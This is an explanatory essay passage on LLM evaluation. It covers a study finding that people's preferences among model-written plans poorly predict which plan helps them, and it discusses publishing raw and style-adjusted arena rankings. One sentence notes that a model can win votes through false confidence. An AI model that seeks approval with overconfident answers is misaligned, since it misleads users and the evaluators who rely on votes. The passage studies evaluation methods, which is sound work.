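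Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, compared what people preferred with what helped them. They built a website, Planorama, where 126 people solved maths and trivia questions using plans written by language models. Each of the 300 questions had two plans, which broke the problem into steps but never gave the answer, so people had to solve it themselves with a calculator or a search tool.

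For each question, participants read both plans and chose the one that seemed more likely to help. The site then assigned them one of the two at random, regardless of that choice. It recorded whether their first answer was correct and how long they took, up to a limit of three minutes. Random assignment makes the test fair because participants who were good at judging plans didn't get to use their preferred ones more often.

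Skilled people can succeed with a bad plan, so a simple average could mistake a lucky assignment for a helpful plan. Balepur and colleagues dealt with this by using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In simplified form:

chance of a correct first answer = 1 / (1 + e^−γ(θ − β))

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. The formula closely resembles the Bradley-Terry model, with the person and the question as the two competitors. A second equation uses the same skill and difficulty to predict how long correct answers take. One plan is more helpful than another if it gives the same question a lower β.

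People's preferences identified the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reward models and an LLM judge did no better. Participants were about as fast and accurate with plans they had rejected as with plans they had chosen, so the result wasn't just due to different people needing different plans. Part of the shortfall is probably noise in the measure of helpfulness. The study recorded 4,388 attempts with 600 plans, or about seven per plan, so even perfect judges would have disagreed with some of the results.

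Participants tended to prefer shorter plans and plans that repeated words from the question, but neither feature predicted which plan helped. Style adjustment should work here, because an analyst could remove the effect of brevity without removing information about helpfulness. But an analyst who assumed that people always overvalue length, and subtracted a length bonus estimated on an arena, would have made the bias towards short plans worse.

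But adjusting for brevity would solve only part of the problem. Balepur and colleagues examined 129 cases in which people had preferred the less helpful plan. These people had missed flaws, been drawn to steps that looked appealing, or avoided an unfamiliar method that worked. Counting words and headings would not detect any of these mistakes. Some plans also failed because people carried out the steps badly, even though every step was valid. Fact-checking would not have caught this problem, which the researchers found only by watching people use the plans.

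The study covers short puzzles with a single right answer, and the plans are a special kind of text. It also didn't build raw and style-adjusted rankings of models and compare them with task success. The evidence therefore gives reason to doubt that preferences measure helpfulness well, but it doesn't show how much a style adjustment would narrow the gap between the two.

### Publishing both rankings

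Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, which makes sense because no outside measure has shown that either is better. Publishing both matters most when they differ a lot. A reader who sees that GPT-5.3 is 47th by one method and first by the other knows not to rely on either rank alone. When a model ranks nearly the same in both, the reader at least doesn't need to worry about the listed style features. Zilinskas and colleagues also want arenas to fix the style features in advance, so that an arena can't choose them for the ranking they produce.

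One drawback of publishing both ranks is that companies will quote whichever is higher, as Meta did when it advertised Maverick's raw score. Most visitors will look only at the default view, so the arena still has to choose a default, and both Arena and the French site have chosen the adjusted ranking. Readers may also wrongly assume that a model's true rank must lie between the two, when a model that wins votes with false confidence may be too high in both.

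These are reasons to explain the rankings carefully, not to hide one of them. Publishing both takes almost no extra work, since the arena has already calculated them. This would report the uncertainty, but reducing it requires new evidence.

The most useful comparisons for checking whether the adjusted ranking tracks helpfulness are those where the two rankings disagree. In the French data, the raw and formatting-adjusted scores predict different winners in only 7,273 of 137,113 comparisons, or 5.3%. Correlations with benchmarks depend mostly on pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, so they don't help much in choosing between the rankings. An arena could instead take a random sample of the 7,273 comparisons and have experts check which answer was more correct and complete, without seeing the vote. If the experts sided with the adjusted ranking 55% of the time, about 780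 clear judgements would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference from an even split. The experts would need to verify the claims in each answer, because an overall impression could reflect their own taste for bold text.
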